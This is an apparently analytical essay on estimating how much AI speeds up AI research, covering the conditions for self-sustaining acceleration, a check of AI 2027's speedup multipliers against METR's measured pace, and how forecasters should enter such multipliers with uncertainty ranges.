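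*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) takes the same idea further by assuming that the share of tasks only people can do shrinks by a fixed percentage for each 1% improvement in technology. This remaining share is the natural thing to track when tasks are complements, because going from 98% to 99% automated halves the human work, just as going from 0% to 50% does. But the model leaves out bottlenecks in experiment compute, so it can't be used to convert the fraction of tasks automated into a realistic pace of research for a company short of chips.

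Cunningham and colleagues avoid the fraction altogether and ask how much research effort rises when models improve by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They want to know when AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips. Progress does so if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- the return to research, or how fast algorithms improve relative to growth in research effort. They use 1, because both have roughly tripled each year;
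- the response of capabilities to better algorithms. Multiplying effective compute by e, about 2.7, adds about 6.5 index points;
- the proportional rise in research effort for each additional point.

The last number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Claude Code in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on productivity. If Anthropic's staff were right in March 2026 that AI had quadrupled their output, research effort rose by about (ln 4)/16 ≈ 9% per point, which is below the required 15%.

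The first two numbers come from data, though some estimates of algorithmic progress are several times higher. The 9% depends on a staff poll whose result Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high, and on treating researcher uplift as total research effort. With Greenblatt's exponent, the figure would be about 5%. On the other hand, the 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been growing.

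### Checking AI 2027's multipliers

AI 2027 made its forecasts in April 2025, before most of this evidence existed. In its scenario, AI makes the leading company's algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, 2 times as fast with later versions of the same system, and 3 times as fast in January 2027. Mowshowitz judges that METR's finding of a doubled pace puts reality several months ahead of this schedule.

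That comparison needs two corrections. METR measured capabilities, whereas AI 2027 forecast algorithmic progress. But AI 2027's multiplier also includes only AI's contribution, and METR credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration. If capabilities grow at 1.9 times the old pace with AI and would grow at 1.18 times without it, and training compute supplies half of the old pace either way, the multiplier on algorithms is

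(1.9 − 0.5)/(1.18 − 0.5) ≈ 2.1.

If training compute supplies only a third, the multiplier is a little under 1.9. Either figure is close to what AI 2027 forecast for late 2026. If AI caused the whole acceleration, the multiplier would be between 2.4 and 2.8, and Mowshowitz's "several months ahead" would be about right.

The baselines also differ. METR's earlier period includes some help from AI systems that AI 2027's comparison excludes, so METR's comparison gives a slightly lower number. The uncertainty in the pace is a larger problem. If AI caused all of the acceleration, the ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3, would give multipliers on algorithms of about 1.5 and 5. The evidence is compatible with AI 2027's schedule, but also with one that is half a year faster or slower.

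The scenario's later figures are harder to check. Under Greenblatt's formula, if experiment compute stays on trend, a superhuman coder would need to provide a serial uplift of about 19 to reach the scenario's multiplier of 5, and a superhuman AI researcher would need to provide about 350 to reach 25. The 12x in Anthropic's Slack polls converts to a multiplier of only 3.9. AI with much better research taste might reach the scenario's figures by learning more from each experiment, but no current data show how large that effect could be.

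In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, said its new model predicted full coding automation about three to five years later than its old one, in significant part because the new model predicted smaller speedups along the way. Cotra thinks METR's report, taken at face value, implies much shorter timelines than the group has projected.

### Entering an input

A modeler should begin with how the model defines the input: whether it refers to algorithms or capabilities, whether it measures serial or parallel labor, and what the company could use in the comparison without AI. The best evidence is the estimate that needs the fewest conversions and comes from the right people at the right date. For a multiplier on capabilities at Anthropic in October 2026, the best evidence is METR's estimate of the pace, which needs only a correction for causes other than AI.

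Each assumption in the conversion should be a range. The central multiplier in this example is 1.6. Varying the pace from 1.3 to 3 while holding AI's share of the acceleration at 80% gives multipliers from 1.2 to 2.1. Varying AI's share from 50% to 100% while holding the pace at 1.9 gives 1.3 to 1.9. Setting both to their extremes in the same direction would widen the range to 1.1 to 3.0, but independent errors are unlikely to line up that way. Adding the squares of the two errors on a logarithmic scale and taking the square root gives about 1.1 to 2.2.

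The entry would then be "1.6 (1.1 to 2.2), Anthropic, October 2026, capabilities on well-specified tasks", with a note that the share due to AI is a judgement. A model of the whole industry needs a range that starts below 1.1, because OpenAI's capability scores showed no break in trend in early 2026. If a model starts in 2027, the modeller should either move the start of the simulation back to October 2026 or explain how they carried the figure forward.

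A task fraction needs the same labels, plus how the tasks are weighted and how fast AI does its share. The modeler should sample the fraction, that speed and the exponent on labor jointly, and discard combinations that imply a pace far outside the measured range. Sampling them independently would include cases such as 90% automation with no visible acceleration.

Other inputs have to match the date. If the model's starting rate of algorithmic progress is from late 2026, it already includes AI's help, so the modeler must divide out that help before applying a multiplier. The modeler can run the model at both ends of the range. If the forecast barely changes, as with the starting fraction in METR's small model, better data on how fast the input is changing will help more than a more precise starting value.
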